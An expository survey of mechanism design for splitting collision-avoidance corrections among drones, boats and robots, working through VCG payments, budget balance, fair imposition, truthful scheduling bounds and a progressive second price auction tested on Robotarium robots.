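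d’Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, prove that a truthful, efficient and balanced mechanism always exists when each agent has only two possible types. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) shows that gaps matter for revenue as well, because the standard efficient mechanism no longer earns as much as it could. How useful this is for safety corrections depends on whether a regulator can really sort operators into a few cost classes. That seems plausible for battery use and much less so for missed weddings.

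### Returning the surplus

If no payment rule balances exactly, the planner could charge too much and return most of the excess. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), which uses language models to search for good rebate formulas, states the central condition that an agent's rebate must not depend on its own bid, or the agent would have a new reason to lie.

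Suppose again that every coefficient lies between 1 and 2, and start from the charges of 18, 27 and 27. A simple rebate gives each agent a third of the smallest surplus that any report from that agent could have produced. For agent 1 the smallest surplus is 72, so it gets back 24. For agents 2 and 3 it is 57.6, which would have arisen if that agent had reported 1, so each gets 19.2. No rebate exceeds a third of the actual surplus, so the planner never runs a deficit. It returns 62.4 of the 72 and has to dispose of the other 9.6 outside the group.

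Even with this rebate, the money left over makes the agents worse off than equal shares would. They bear 36 in corrections and lose 9.6 in money, a total of 45.6, whereas they would have borne 40 under equal shares without any payments. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, judge mechanisms by what agents keep after subtracting the money lost to outsiders, and ask whether a less efficient allocation might then be better, as equal shares would be here.

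A better rebate can remove the deficit. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) points out that every Groves mechanism without a deficit amounts to charging the usual VCG payments and returning part of them, so the planner can search for a good h directly. In the example, it can set the reference share at 4.15 instead of 4. Agent 1 then receives 12.81, the others pay 6.46 each, and only 0.11 is left over. The planner never runs a deficit for any coefficients between 1 and 2, and the most it can be left with is 3.57, when all three coefficients are 2. The guarantee to the agents is slightly weaker, since each is now assured only of doing no worse than by contributing 4.15 units, which costs less than 8% more than contributing 4. The planner also has to know the range of coefficients, because if they could be anything above zero, a very unequal set would bring the deficit back.

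For auctions of identical items, Hervé Moulin and, independently, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer worked out which rebates return the largest fraction of the payments in the worst case. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) describes their solution, which computes each agent's rebate from the sorted bids of the other agents. The solution doesn't apply directly to safety corrections, where the cost of a unit rises with the agent's share.

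### Honest on average

The planner can balance its budget exactly if it settles for a weaker kind of honesty. d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), charge each agent for the costs it can be *expected* to impose on the others, given its report and a shared belief about everyone else. Call this expected cost G_i. With three agents, agent i pays

p_i = G_i − ½ · (G_j + G_k).

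Each G is added once and half of it is subtracted twice, so the payments always add up to zero. Agent i cannot influence G_j or G_k, so on average its payment varies with the costs of the others, as a Groves payment does. Reporting its cost honestly is therefore its best choice if the others are honest and the shared belief is right.

The two vehicle classes show what the agents give up. Suppose everyone believes that any given vehicle has a coefficient of 1 with probability 80%. The expected cost to the others is then 16.49 if an agent reports 1 and 24.67 if it reports 2. In our example, agent 1 reports 1 and receives the difference, 8.18, of which the other two pay 4.09 each. Agent 1 still loses 9.82, whereas it would have lost only 8 by reporting 2. Honesty was its best choice before it knew anything about its neighbours, because under the shared belief they are unlikely to both have a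 coefficient of 2. But if agent 1 could see that both were carrying fragile cargo, it would falsely report 2.

Simple versions of this mechanism also need an agent's beliefs about others to be independent of its own cost. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition very restrictive and show that a weaker one is enough when there are finitely many types. Independence is doubtful in airspace because a headwind makes detours expensive for everyone, so an operator with high costs that day would rightly expect its neighbours to have them too. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies this kind of common shock and finds a generalised version of the mechanism that is efficient and balanced, but he also proves that these two properties conflict with a weak requirement of robustness. A traffic authority would therefore have to be fairly confident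 in its statistics before relying on the method.

### Who has the right of way

Even with a balanced budget, an agent that has the right of way would refuse a mechanism that leaves it with a loss of 9.82. Suppose now that only one of the two drones turns. The delivery company booked first and has the right of way, so the photographer must turn unless the company agrees to. Each operator knows its own cost of turning and believes that the other's is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €30. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no mechanism can then always make the drone with the lower cost turn, be worth joining for both operators, and run without outside money. The result holds even if honesty only has to be the best choice on average.

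If the true costs are €4 for the company and €30 for the photographer, then under VCG payments the photographer pays €4, the cost that relieving it imposes on the company, and the company receives €30, the cost it spares the photographer. The mechanism therefore loses €26, the entire gain from the deal. Averaged over all possible costs, the gain is €5 per encounter, and by Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula the smallest subsidy that makes efficient dealing possible is also €5.

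Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals must fail. Under the beliefs in this example, the operators do best on average with a simple game in which the company names a price, the photographer makes an offer, and they settle on the midpoint if the offer is higher. In equilibrium both shade their bids, with the company asking for two-thirds of its cost plus €7.50 and the photographer offering two-thirds of its cost plus €2.50. If turning would cost the company €4 and the photographer €30, the bids are €10.17 and €22.50, and the company turns for €16.33. If turning would cost the photographer only €10, the offer is €9.17 and there is no deal, so the photographer turns at a cost of €10 when the company could have turned for €4. Deals happen only when the photographer's cost exceeds the company's by at least €7.50, but they still capture 84% of the possible gain.

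A regulator could also post a price and let the company turn its drone for that amount if both sides agree. This rule is truthful and balances the budget. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a well-chosen price secures at least half of the possible gain if the buyer's median value exceeds the seller's median cost. For the two drones, a price of €15 secures 75%. The rule takes little computation, so it seems a serious competitor to the more elaborate schemes.

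Sharing the right of way changes the result. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) study partners who each own part of an asset and want it to go to whoever values it most. If the partners' values come from the same distribution, equal ownership always allows an efficient, balanced and voluntary solution, while sole ownership never does. With two partners and evenly spread values, such a solution is possible as long as neither owns more than 79%. This works because a part-owner doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling. Exaggerating its value would help it as a seller but hurt it as a buyer, so smaller payments are enough to keep it honest.

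Suppose the drones would otherwise toss a coin, so that each operator in effect owns half the right of way. In the bidding game that Cramton and colleagues propose, each operator submits a bid, and the higher bidder keeps its course and pays the other the difference between the bids. With costs between €0 and €30, the equilibrium bid is the square of the cost divided by 60. The company bids 27 cents and the photographer bids €15, so the photographer pays the company €14.73 to turn. For any pair of costs, the budget balances and the drone with the lower cost turns. Both operators gain on average, but either can lose in a particular encounter. If the photographer's cost were €10, the company would receive only €1.40 for a €4 detour, which is worse than the coin toss would be on average.

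Cramton and colleagues suggest the same approach for landing slots, which US regulators had proposed to allocate by lottery. Airlines would hold shares equal to their chances in the lottery and then bid. Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, find that the best ownership shares are typically unequal if some operators tend to have higher costs than others.

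### When the correction is divisible

These theorems assume that the right of way is indivisible or that its value is proportional to the share. McAfee notes that efficient exchange may be possible, even between a sole owner and a buyer, when the quantity is continuous. In the example with three agents, suppose agent 1 has the right of way, so that agents 2 and 3 must make 6 units each without an agreement. If the planner must allow for any positive coefficient, it has to spend at least 24 on payments that ensure truthful reports and an efficient outcome while leaving nobody worse off than without an agreement. The corresponding figure is 2.67 when the agents start from equal shares, which fits the pattern in Cramton and colleagues.

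If everyone knows that all coefficients lie between 1 and 2, the order reverses. When agent 1 starts with the whole correction, the planner can pay it only 30 and charge the others 16.20 each, which leaves a surplus of 2.40. Starting from equal shares still leaves a deficit of 2.67. An agent with a coefficient of at most 2 should always do some of the correction, so moving some of it away from agent 1 is always worthwhile. Here that cuts the total cost from 72 to 36, which leaves plenty of money to reward honesty. Equal shares may already be the best division, and moving away from them here saves only 4.

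Lopsided rights aren't necessarily better, because starting from them leaves agents 2 and 3 each with a loss of 25.20 instead of 14.67 and gives agent 1 a profit. Divisibility also doesn't guarantee efficiency when the gain from trade is uncertain. McKelvey and Page (2000) prove in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* that when utility is quadratic in the amount traded, the outcomes of such bargaining stay too close to the starting point on average.

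### Operators that act together

Truthfulness protects against an agent that lies alone. If all three agents double their reports, the split doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratios of the coefficients. But with a reference share of 0, the planner's payout doubles from 96 to 192. Laffont and Maskin prove that an efficient, truthful mechanism resists manipulation by the whole group if and only if its payments balance. Intuitively, balanced payments leave no outside money for the group to extract.

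Collusion by smaller groups is harder to prevent. Suppose that, under the rule with a reference share of 4, agent 1 pays agent 2 a bribe of 4 to report a coefficient of 4 instead of 2. Agent 1 then appears to be sparing agent 2 a higher cost, so its payment from the planner rises from 14 to 25.03. Agent 1's share of the correction grows to 6.86 units, but its loss, including the bribe, still falls from 4 to 2.48. Agent 2 pays the planner more but makes less of the correction, and with the bribe its loss falls from 14.67 to 12.87. The planner's deficit grows from 2.67 to 7.31. Laffont and Maskin show that no efficient mechanism in their model is immune to such collusion, and their proof requires only one pair that can coordinate.

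Green and Laffont have a more reassuring result that in a large economy, a small coalition is unlikely to gain much per member, so it may not be worth forming. This result doesn't cover a near-collision among only three drones. However, agents that meet for a few seconds have little time to negotiate a bribe, unless the same operators meet every day.

An operator that owns two of the vehicles can gain from a false report without paying a bribe. If agents 1 and 2 belong to the same company but are registered under different names, the company loses 4 + 14.67 = 18.67 with honest reports and 15.35 with the false report for agent 2. The planner could restore the incentive to be honest by treating the two vehicles as a single agent with a reference share of 8, but the company would then lose 20, so it has a reason to hide the common ownership.

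Under the same rule, an agent does not gain by pretending that its one vehicle is two. Agent 1 could pose as two vehicles that each have a coefficient of 2 and each make half of its correction. The planner would then see four identical agents, lower the reference share to 3 and pay nobody, so agent 1 would lose 18 instead of 4.

Inventing a vehicle is more dangerous. Suppose agent 1 registers a fourth drone that doesn't exist and reports an enormous coefficient for it. The phantom's share is practically zero, so nobody notices that it never moves. But the reference share again falls from 4 to 3, and agent 1 now receives 22.50 instead of 14. The phantom owes 15.75, so agent 1 loses money if it has to pay that bill. If the phantom's account can disappear without paying, agent 1 keeps the extra 8.50. A deposit for every registered vehicle would remove the gain. Under a rule that divides the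 correction equally regardless of cost, the same phantom would be a safety problem, because the planner would assign 3 of the 12 units to a drone that doesn't exist.

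## Honest reporting when the aim is an equal burden

VCG payments make each agent want the lowest total cost, weighted or not, so they can give agents a reason to misreport when the planner wants the egalitarian split. With honest reports, that split costs 37.06 in total. If agent 1 understates its cost by reporting a₁ = ½ instead of 1, the egalitarian formula assigns shares of 6, 3 and 3, which is the utilitarian split. The total cost falls to 36, and the payments leave agent 1 better off by 1.06.

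An egalitarian planner therefore needs different payments. Whether suitable ones exist depends mainly on how much each agent knows that the planner doesn't.

### When each agent has one private number

In the three-agent example, let agent i's workload be w_i = ½ · Δ_i², so that the agent's cost is a_i · w_i. In *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, Archer and Tardos prove that for costs of this form, payments can make a division rule truthful if and only if an agent's workload never rises when it reports a higher coefficient, for any fixed reports from the others. Roger Myerson had worked out the corresponding theory for auctions in 1981.

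To see why the condition is necessary, suppose an agent gets one more unit of workload if it reports a coefficient of 2 than if it reports 1. An agent whose true coefficient is 2 would report it only if the planner paid at least 2 extra. But the extra unit costs an agent whose true coefficient is 1 only 1, so that agent would then report 2 as well, and no payment would make both agents report honestly.

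The egalitarian split meets the condition. If agent i reports r, its share is 12/(1 + X√r), where X is the sum of 1/√a_j over the other agents. This share falls as r rises. The splits for every other p ≥ 1 also meet the condition.

Some reasonable-looking procedures can give an agent more work when it reports a higher cost, so no payments can make them truthful. Archer and Tardos give the example of a planner who assigns indivisible jobs one at a time, largest first, to whichever agent would then have the lower cost. With jobs of 2, 1.1 and 1.1 units and two agents whose costs per unit are almost equal, the agent with the slightly lower cost gets the large job and the other gets both small ones, or 2.2 units in total. If the first agent raises its reported cost to just above the other's, its work increases from 2 units to 2.2.

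If a rule meets the condition, Archer and Tardos's formula gives the payments. Suppose everyone knows that no coefficient exceeds 4. The least that the planner can pay agent i, if no honest agent is ever to lose money, is

a_i · w_i(a_i) + (the area under w_i between a_i and 4).

Here w_i(r) is the workload that agent i would get by reporting r. The first term covers the agent's cost, and the area is its profit. For comparison, the table shows the utilitarian split, with payments from the same formula.

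| Split | Agent 1's cost | Agent 1's profit | Cost of agents 2 and 3, each | Profit of agents 2 and 3, each | Planner pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 12.35 | 22.18 | 12.35 | 9.41 | 78.07 |
| Utilitarian | 18 | 21.60 | 9 | 5.14 | 67.89 |

Agent 1's profit under the egalitarian split depends heavily on the cap of 4. It would be 107 with a cap of 100 and infinite with no cap. The egalitarian split gives an agent some work however high its report, and the area under its workload curve grows without limit.

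### Equal costs but unequal outcomes

The egalitarian split costs every agent 12.35, but after the payments agent 1 is 12.77 better off than its neighbours. The planner may adjust each agent's payment by any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. This lets it close the gap for one set of coefficients but not for all of them.

No payments that satisfy the formula can leave all three agents equally well off for every combination of coefficients. When one agent's coefficient rises, that agent loses the area under its workload curve over the interval, so the others would have to lose the same amount. Now let the coefficients change from 1, 2, 2 to 2, 4, 2. If agent 1's coefficient rises first, each agent loses 9.82 and then 12.36, or 22.18 in total. If agent 2's rises first, each agent loses 9.41 and then 11.91, or 21.32 in total. These totals would have to be equal because both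 orders start and end with the same coefficients, but they differ.

The utilitarian split does allow equal outcomes. Under VCG payments with a reference share of 12, every agent's loss equals the lowest total cost, here 36. If all coefficients lie between 1 and 4, the planner can also hand back 16 to each agent without ever running a deficit. Each agent then loses 20, but all three would prefer equal shares without payments, under which nobody loses more than 16.

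### Several corrections with unrelated costs

One private number may be enough to describe an operator whose cost is proportional to its delay, but not one whose photograph would be spoiled by a detour to the left but not to the right. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) studies the general case, in which agents must divide indivisible tasks, each agent has a separate private cost for each task, and the planner wants to minimise the highest total cost borne by any one agent. The paper discusses computers sharing tasks, but the tasks could equally be evasive manoeuvres.

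Suppose any of three drones could resolve each of three conflicts by making a detour. Each detour costs drone 1 €10 and each of the others €10.10. VCG gives each task to whoever can do it most cheaply, so drone 1 makes all three detours at a cost of €30. If each drone made one detour, the highest cost to any drone would be €10.10. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) uses an example of this kind to show that, with n agents, VCG's highest cost can come arbitrarily close to n times the best possible. It can't exceed n times the best possible, because VCG minimises the total cost, and the total under the best division is at most n times that division's highest cost.

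In this example, VCG pays drone 1 the second-lowest cost for each detour, €30.30 in all, so its owner gains 30 cents and has little reason to complain. The highest cost before payments matters when money can't make up for the burden, for example if three detours would drain drone 1's battery or make its passenger miss a train.

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below n. To see how truthfulness gets in the way, consider the condition that replaces monotonicity when there are several private numbers. Suppose an agent changes its reported costs from t to t′, and its tasks change from x to x′, where x_j is 1 if it does task j and 0 if not. Any truthful mechanism must satisfy

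Σ (x′_j − x_j) · (t′_j − t_j) ≤ 0.

Suppose two agents must share four detours, and each detour has a cost of 1 for whichever agent takes it. A mechanism gives each agent two. Agent 2's costs for its own two detours then fall almost to zero, and its costs for the other two rise to 1.01. Taking away a detour whose cost to agent 2 fell, or giving it one whose cost rose, would add a positive term to the sum, so the allocation cannot change. Agent 1 still bears a cost of 2, although the highest cost would be only about 1.01 if agent 2 took over one of its detours. Nisan and Ronen used arguments of this kind to prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below 2.

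Over the next twenty years, the best bound that didn't depend on n rose only from 2 to 3. A later bound grew like √n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) then proved in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* that the factor is exactly n, even for a planner with unlimited computing power.

Christodoulou and colleagues represent each agent as a point and each task as a line between the only two agents that can do it at a reasonable cost. For each task, the mechanism sets a threshold for one of the two agents based on the other agent's cost. The agent with the threshold gets the task if its own cost is below it. The researchers look for a star, in which one agent, the root, shares one task with each of the n − 1 others, and each of these others has a cost of about z for its task. They first show that for some root the thresholds add up to roughly (n − 1)·z or more.

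The harder step is to handle all the tasks of the star at once, because each threshold describes what happens when the root's cost for one task changes, and a mechanism could respond differently when several costs change together. Christodoulou and colleagues put very many parallel tasks between each pair of agents and show that in some star among them, the root gets every task even if all its costs are just below their thresholds. The root then bears about (n − 1)·z, whereas each of the others could have done its own task for z. Adding a task of cost z that only the root can do raises the root's total to about n·z and leaves the best achievable maximum at about z.

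### What chance and divisible tasks change

A planner can do better by drawing lots or splitting tasks. If tasks are divisible and an agent's cost is proportional to its share of the task, an earlier mechanism by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács guarantees a factor of (n + 1)/2. It splits each task in inverse proportion to the squares of the agents' costs, so an agent with a cost of 1 does four-fifths of a task and an agent with a cost of 2 does one-fifth. In the example with three drones, it divides each detour into nearly equal thirds, which is almost ideal.

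Until September 2026, nobody had ruled out a randomised mechanism that achieves a constant factor regardless of the number of agents. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) then ruled this out for lotteries over a finite or countable list of deterministic truthful mechanisms, by proving that their factor must be at least about 0.086·(n − 1). In November, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) raised the lower bound to (n + 1)/2 and extended it to every randomised mechanism and every mechanism that splits tasks. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proved the same bound by a different method.

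The number comes from the same star, where every task costs 1 to either of its two agents and the root has one extra task of its own. A mechanism that treats agents alike gives the root half of each shared task on average, so the root's expected burden is 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2. In the best division it would bear only 1. Using information about the whole star to relieve the root does not improve the guarantee, because Li shows that any truthful mechanism with a bounded factor can be turned into one with the same guarantee in which an agent's chance of getting a task depends, with negligible exceptions, only on the costs of that task.

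For three agents, the best guaranteed factor is therefore 3 for deterministic mechanisms and, by Li's calculation, exactly 2 for randomized ones. For two agents, the factors are 2 and about 1.506. Li's mechanisms are truthful only in expectation, so an agent that knew the random outcome in advance might still gain by lying.

These factors come from worst-case instances with huge numbers of parallel tasks and finely tuned costs. Anastasiadis and colleagues list several settings with better guarantees. If each cost is either "low" or "high", with the same two values for everyone, a deterministic truthful mechanism stays within a factor of 2. If costs are random and the agents are statistically alike, VCG's factor grows more slowly than log n. If each agent has only one private number, Archer and Tardos show that suitable payments make the best division of indivisible tasks truthful, and Dhangwatnotai,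 Dobzinski and colleagues (2011) found a truthful mechanism that comes as close to that division as any fast algorithm can. A regulator that wants to limit the highest cost has a good reason to make operators report one number, such as a cost per minute of delay, and to compute the minutes itself.

### Fair imposition

If money can make up for a detour, the planner can judge the burden after payments. In *Fair imposition*, Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2004) consider a centre that can order any agent to do a task and make any agent pay. Their motivating case was the US military, which relies on civilian airlines for much of its transport. A traffic authority that can order drones to turn is in a similar position. Since agents cannot refuse, Porter and colleagues replace the requirement that they be willing to take part with a limit on what each may lose. They also want the mechanism to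 be truthful and the centre never to pay out more than it collects.

Let v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ be the n agents' costs of doing the task. A mechanism is k-fair if no agent's loss, including payments, exceeds v_k/n. The ideal is 1-fairness, under which the agent with the lowest cost does the task and all n agents share that cost equally.

Suppose three airlines could make a flight at a cost of $750,000, $800,000 and $900,000 respectively. If the first airline flies and the other two pay it $250,000 each, all three lose $250,000. But the first airline could report a cost just under $800,000. It would then collect about $533,000 and lose only about $217,000.

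Porter and colleagues prove that even 2-fairness is impossible if the centre may not run a deficit. The first airline's payment can't depend on its own report as long as it remains the cheapest. Its cost might be just under $800,000, and 2-fairness would then let it lose at most $267,000, so the centre must always pay it at least $533,000. The centre can't charge the other two more than $250,000 each, because either might have a cost just above $750,000, which would then be the second-lowest. The centre therefore collects at most $500,000, which is at least $33,000 less than it must pay.

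3-fairness is possible with three or more agents. In the mechanism Fair3, the agent with the lowest cost does the task and receives the second-lowest cost. Every agent, including that one, also pays 1/n of the second-lowest cost among the other agents. A variant called BoundedFair1 uses the lowest cost among the others instead and achieves 1-fairness, but the centre may have to contribute up to v₂ − v₁.

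| Loss in thousands of dollars | Equal split, if all were honest | Fair3 | BoundedFair1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline with cost 750 | 250 | 250 | 217 |
| Airline with cost 800 | 250 | 300 | 250 |
| Airline with cost 900 | 250 | 267 | 250 |
| Centre's balance | 0 | +67 | −33 |

BoundedFair1 in effect pays the first airline what it could have gained by lying and doesn't pass the bill on to the others.

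Under Fair3, the second airline pays more than the third, although it could have made the flight for less. Porter and colleagues call this a competence penalty. They prove that any truthful mechanism that never runs a deficit and limits losses, even if that limit is as high as the highest cost divided by n, will sometimes charge a bystander with a lower cost more than one with a higher cost.

Fair3 can also produce much worse results. If the third airline's cost is $9 million, the first airline makes the flight and also pays $2.2 million, the second pays $3 million, and the third pays $267,000. All these losses are within the limit of v₃/3, but few people would call them fair. The limit depends on the other agents' costs, so an operator cannot know in advance how much it might lose. The rule with a reference share of 4 gave a more useful guarantee because each agent could work out its own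 cost of an equal share.

Porter and colleagues also argue that requiring efficiency does not limit how fair a mechanism can be, because a centre can reassign the task to the agent with the lowest cost and adjust the payments so that nobody's utility changes. But the adjustment would pay that agent its own reported cost, giving it a reason to overstate that cost. The conclusion still holds for three or more agents, because Fair3 is efficient and meets every requirement from 3-fairness upwards, and a separate argument, based on cases where some agents have zero cost, rules out 2-fairness even for inefficient deterministic mechanisms.

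The results also hold for two tasks whose costs interact, such as an outbound flight and a return flight. In one of Porter and colleagues' examples, agents 1, 2 and 3 would charge 11, 14 and 5 for the first task and 10, 13 and 16 for the second, and agent 2 could do both for 20. The extended Fair3 gives the first task to agent 3 and the second to agent 1. After payments, agents 1, 2 and 3 lose 7, 9 and 4, and the centre keeps 5.

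Most near-collisions involve only two drones, and with two agents no level of k-fairness is possible without a deficit. Under BoundedFair1, the delivery company would turn its drone at a cost of €4 and receive €15, of which the photographer would pay €2 and the authority €13. The deficit is small only if the two lowest costs are similar.

The planner's contribution can also be large when the correction is divisible. The same approach can guarantee that none of the three agents in the running example loses more than 12, a third of the lowest total cost. Agent 1 would then profit by 12, agents 2 and 3 would lose 4 each, and the planner would have to contribute 40. This is more than the correction's entire cost, because losing any one of the three agents makes the work much more expensive for the other two.

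Later research has mostly been about the leftover money. According to the mathematics database MaRDI, works that cite *Fair imposition* include *Fair Groves mechanisms*, *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects* and *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*.

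## Bidding for relief: the progressive second price auction

VCG payments require every agent to report its whole cost function. In the three-agent example, a single number describes that function, but a real operator's costs may follow an irregular curve that the operator may be unwilling to disclose. Network engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1990s, when internet users competed for the capacity of a shared link. *Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second Price Auction* (Lazar and Semret, 1998) proposed an auction in which each bid consists of a quantity and a unit price, and bidders revise their bids until none wants to change. Corbin and colleagues use this progressive second price (PSP) auction to decide how much correction each agent is spared.

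### The auction step by step

A seller has a quantity Q of a divisible good. Buyer i asks for a quantity d_i and offers a price β_i per unit. The seller starts with the highest price and gives each buyer what it asked for until the supply runs out. If two buyers offer the same price and together ask for more than is left, each gets only what the other's full request would leave. For example, if 100 units are for sale and they ask for 60 and 70, they get 30 and 40, and the other 30 units go to lower bidders. This harsh rule simplifies the analysis because buyers will avoid ties.

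Each buyer pays for what its presence takes from the others, at the prices they bid:

p_i = Σ β_j · (what buyer j would get without buyer i − what buyer j gets),

where the sum runs over all the other buyers.

Suppose 100 units are for sale and the other buyers ask for 30 units at 12, 20 at 7, 20 at 4, 10 at 2 and 100 at 1. A buyer who values every unit at 10 does best to ask for 70. It takes 20 units from the buyer who bid 1, 10 from the one who bid 2, and 20 each from those who bid 4 and 7. It pays what those buyers bid for the units they lose, a total of 260 for units it values at 700. Another unit would have to come from the buyer who bid 12, and would cost 12. The price of additional units rises with the quantity, like the rates of a progressive income tax.

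Lazar and Semret programmed each buyer to repeat four steps:

1. Look up the other buyers' current bids and work out what each additional unit would cost.
2. Find the quantity at which the buyer's own marginal value falls to that cost. Ask for slightly less, and offer the marginal value at the quantity asked for.
3. Send this bid only if it raises the buyer's utility by more than ε, the fee for each bid.
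4. Wait one second and start again.

The auction ends when no buyer sends a new bid. The seller can set a reserve price, which has the same effect as a bid by the seller for the whole supply at that price.

### What Lazar and Semret proved

A bid is honest if its price equals the buyer's true marginal value at the quantity it asks for. Lazar and Semret assume that each additional unit is worth less to a buyer than the last. They prove that, whatever the others bid, some honest bid brings the buyer within ε of its best possible utility. A buyer that has chosen the right quantity and takes the other bids as given can therefore gain at most ε by lying about its price. But the right quantity depends on the others' prices, so the buyer has to watch the other bids and react, whereas under a truthful mechanism it could send one honest report and ignore them.

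They also prove that, with a positive reserve price, there is always an honest ε-equilibrium, which is a set of honest bids from which no buyer can gain more than ε by changing its own bid. Let κ be an upper limit on how fast any buyer's marginal value falls as its quantity grows. If buyers have no budget limits, and every buyer that gets anything gets more than √(ε/κ), the total value at such an equilibrium is at most 4Q√(εκ) below the maximum.

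The possible loss shrinks with the square root of the fee, so reducing it to a tenth requires a fee a hundred times smaller, and buyers send more bids when the fee is smaller. Lazar and Semret simulated auctions with 2 to 96 buyers and a fee of 5. Each buyer sent 11.9 bids on average, and the total number of bids grew roughly with the square of the number of buyers.

### Credit for being spared

In Corbin and colleagues' version, the good for sale is avoidance credit, and each auction distributes exactly one unit of it. If N agents take part, an agent with credit c_i makes the share

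Δ_i = (1 − c_i) · S/(N − 1).

Since the credits add up to 1, the shares add up to the safety deficit, S. An agent that wins all the credit does nothing, and the others divide the correction equally.

With three agents and 12 units, Δ_i = 6(1 − c_i). An agent without credit makes 6 units. If agents value credit by the cost it saves them, credit c is worth

v_i(c) = ½ · a_i · 6² − ½ · a_i · (6(1 − c))² = 18 · a_i · (2c − c²)

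to agent i. The marginal value is 36(1 − c) for agent 1 and 72(1 − c) for each of the others. Total value is highest with credits of 0, ½ and ½, where all three marginal values are 36. The shares are then 6, 3 and 3, so the auction can reach the utilitarian split. With a bid fee of 0.01, Lazar and Semret's bound still allows a loss of about 3.4, compared with a minimum total cost of 36.

The conversion only just permits this split, because no agent can make more than S/(N − 1), which is 6 units here. Suppose agents 2 and 3 had a = 100. In the lowest-cost split, agent 1 would make 11.8 units, and the total cost would be 70.6. Under the conversion, agent 1 makes 6 units, the others make 3 each, and the total cost is 918. The limit tightens as the group grows. With ten agents, no agent can make more than a ninth of the correction, which is only 11% above an equal share. The "socially optimal"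 allocation is then optimal only among splits in which no agent does much more than average.

This seems easy to repair. The planner could issue N − 1 units of credit and let no agent hold more than one. With Δ_i = (1 − c_i) · S, every split would be possible. Conflicts between two agents don't need the repair, because the two formulas are the same when N = 2.

The auction can also split a correction inefficiently when boats differ in control authority. Suppose two boats need a correction of 12 units, their authorities are 12 and 6, and their owners equally dislike turning. If both bid from the same valuation of credit, each gets half the credit and makes 6 units of the correction, so boat 1 turns at 0.5 radians per second and boat 2 at 1. The split with the lowest total cost is 9.6 and 2.4 units, with turns of 0.8 and 0.4. The equal split's total cost is 56% higher. An owner could avoid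 this by valuing credit according to its boat's current authority, but the valuations in Corbin and colleagues' experiment don't include authority. Even a correct bid may go out of date, since authority changes as the boats turn and the credits stay fixed until the next auction.

### Four robots on a test bed

Corbin and colleagues tried the auction at the Robotarium on four robots that drove on wheels at 10 centimetres per second. Robot 1 drove in one direction, and the other three came towards it along a parallel line 10 centimetres away. Since the robots had to stay 12 centimetres apart, robot 1 had a conflict with each of the others in turn.

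Each robot's valuation of credit, which grew eightfold with every encounter, was

v_i(c) = γ^(n_i) · (1 − e^(−kc)),  with γ = 8 and k = 5,

where n_i is the number of encounters robot i has already been in. For any two robots, setting their marginal values equal and solving for the first robot's credit gives

c₁ = ½ + (n₁ − n₂) · ln γ / (2k).

Each additional encounter is therefore worth (ln 8)/10, or about 0.208, in credit. Robot 1 met three newcomers, so the formula gives credits of 0.5, 0.7079 and 0.9159, exactly the values Corbin and colleagues report. Robot 1 would have won all the credit against a fourth newcomer.

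The auction was compared with the usual least-squares filter, using the same barrier function and settings, and both kept the robots far enough apart. The table shows how much each robot had to turn beyond its nominal plan, in radians.

| Robot | Least-squares filter | Auction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.201 | 3.395 | −35% |
| 2 | 1.610 | 1.664 | +3% |
| 3 | 1.713 | 2.147 | +25% |
| 4 | 2.178 | 3.458 | +59% |
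| Total | 10.702 | 10.664 | −0.4% |

Under the filter, robot 1 did about half of the turning in the experiment. With the auction it did about a third, and robot 4 turned slightly more than robot 1. Total turning also fell, but the drop is too small to count as a saving with only one set of figures for each controller. So the auction moved effort from robot 1, which met every other robot, to the robots that met only robot 1, with no visible disadvantage to the group.

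This is evidence that a changing division of the correction works on real hardware, but it is much weaker evidence for an auction. The experimenters chose the valuations, which depended only on the number of past encounters, so a computer that counted encounters could have used the formula for c₁ to produce the same credits without any bids. No robot tried to cheat, although a robot that behaved throughout as if credit were worth eight times its true value would get the same extra credit as one with an additional encounter.

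The valuation also rises with each encounter, regardless of how much of the correction the robot made. Robot 1 made only 8% of the correction in its third encounter, but its valuation would then rise as much as if it had made all of it. Corbin and colleagues don't report what the robots paid, and they leave long-term fairness to later work, possibly with karma credits.

### Equilibria in which nobody pays

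Corbin and colleagues state that honest bidding is weakly dominant in this auction, meaning that it is never worse than any other bid, whatever the other agents do. This is stronger than what Lazar and Semret proved. Suppose agent 2 makes the honest bid from the equilibrium above, ½ unit of credit at a price of 36, while the others ask for all the credit at 40. Agent 2 gets nothing. If it exaggerates and offers 41 for the same ½ unit, it pays 20 for credit worth 27 to it, a gain of 7. A different honest bid, 0.44 units at 40.32, would gain it slightly more, 7.11. An honest price is therefore sure to be best only if the agent also asks for the right quantity.

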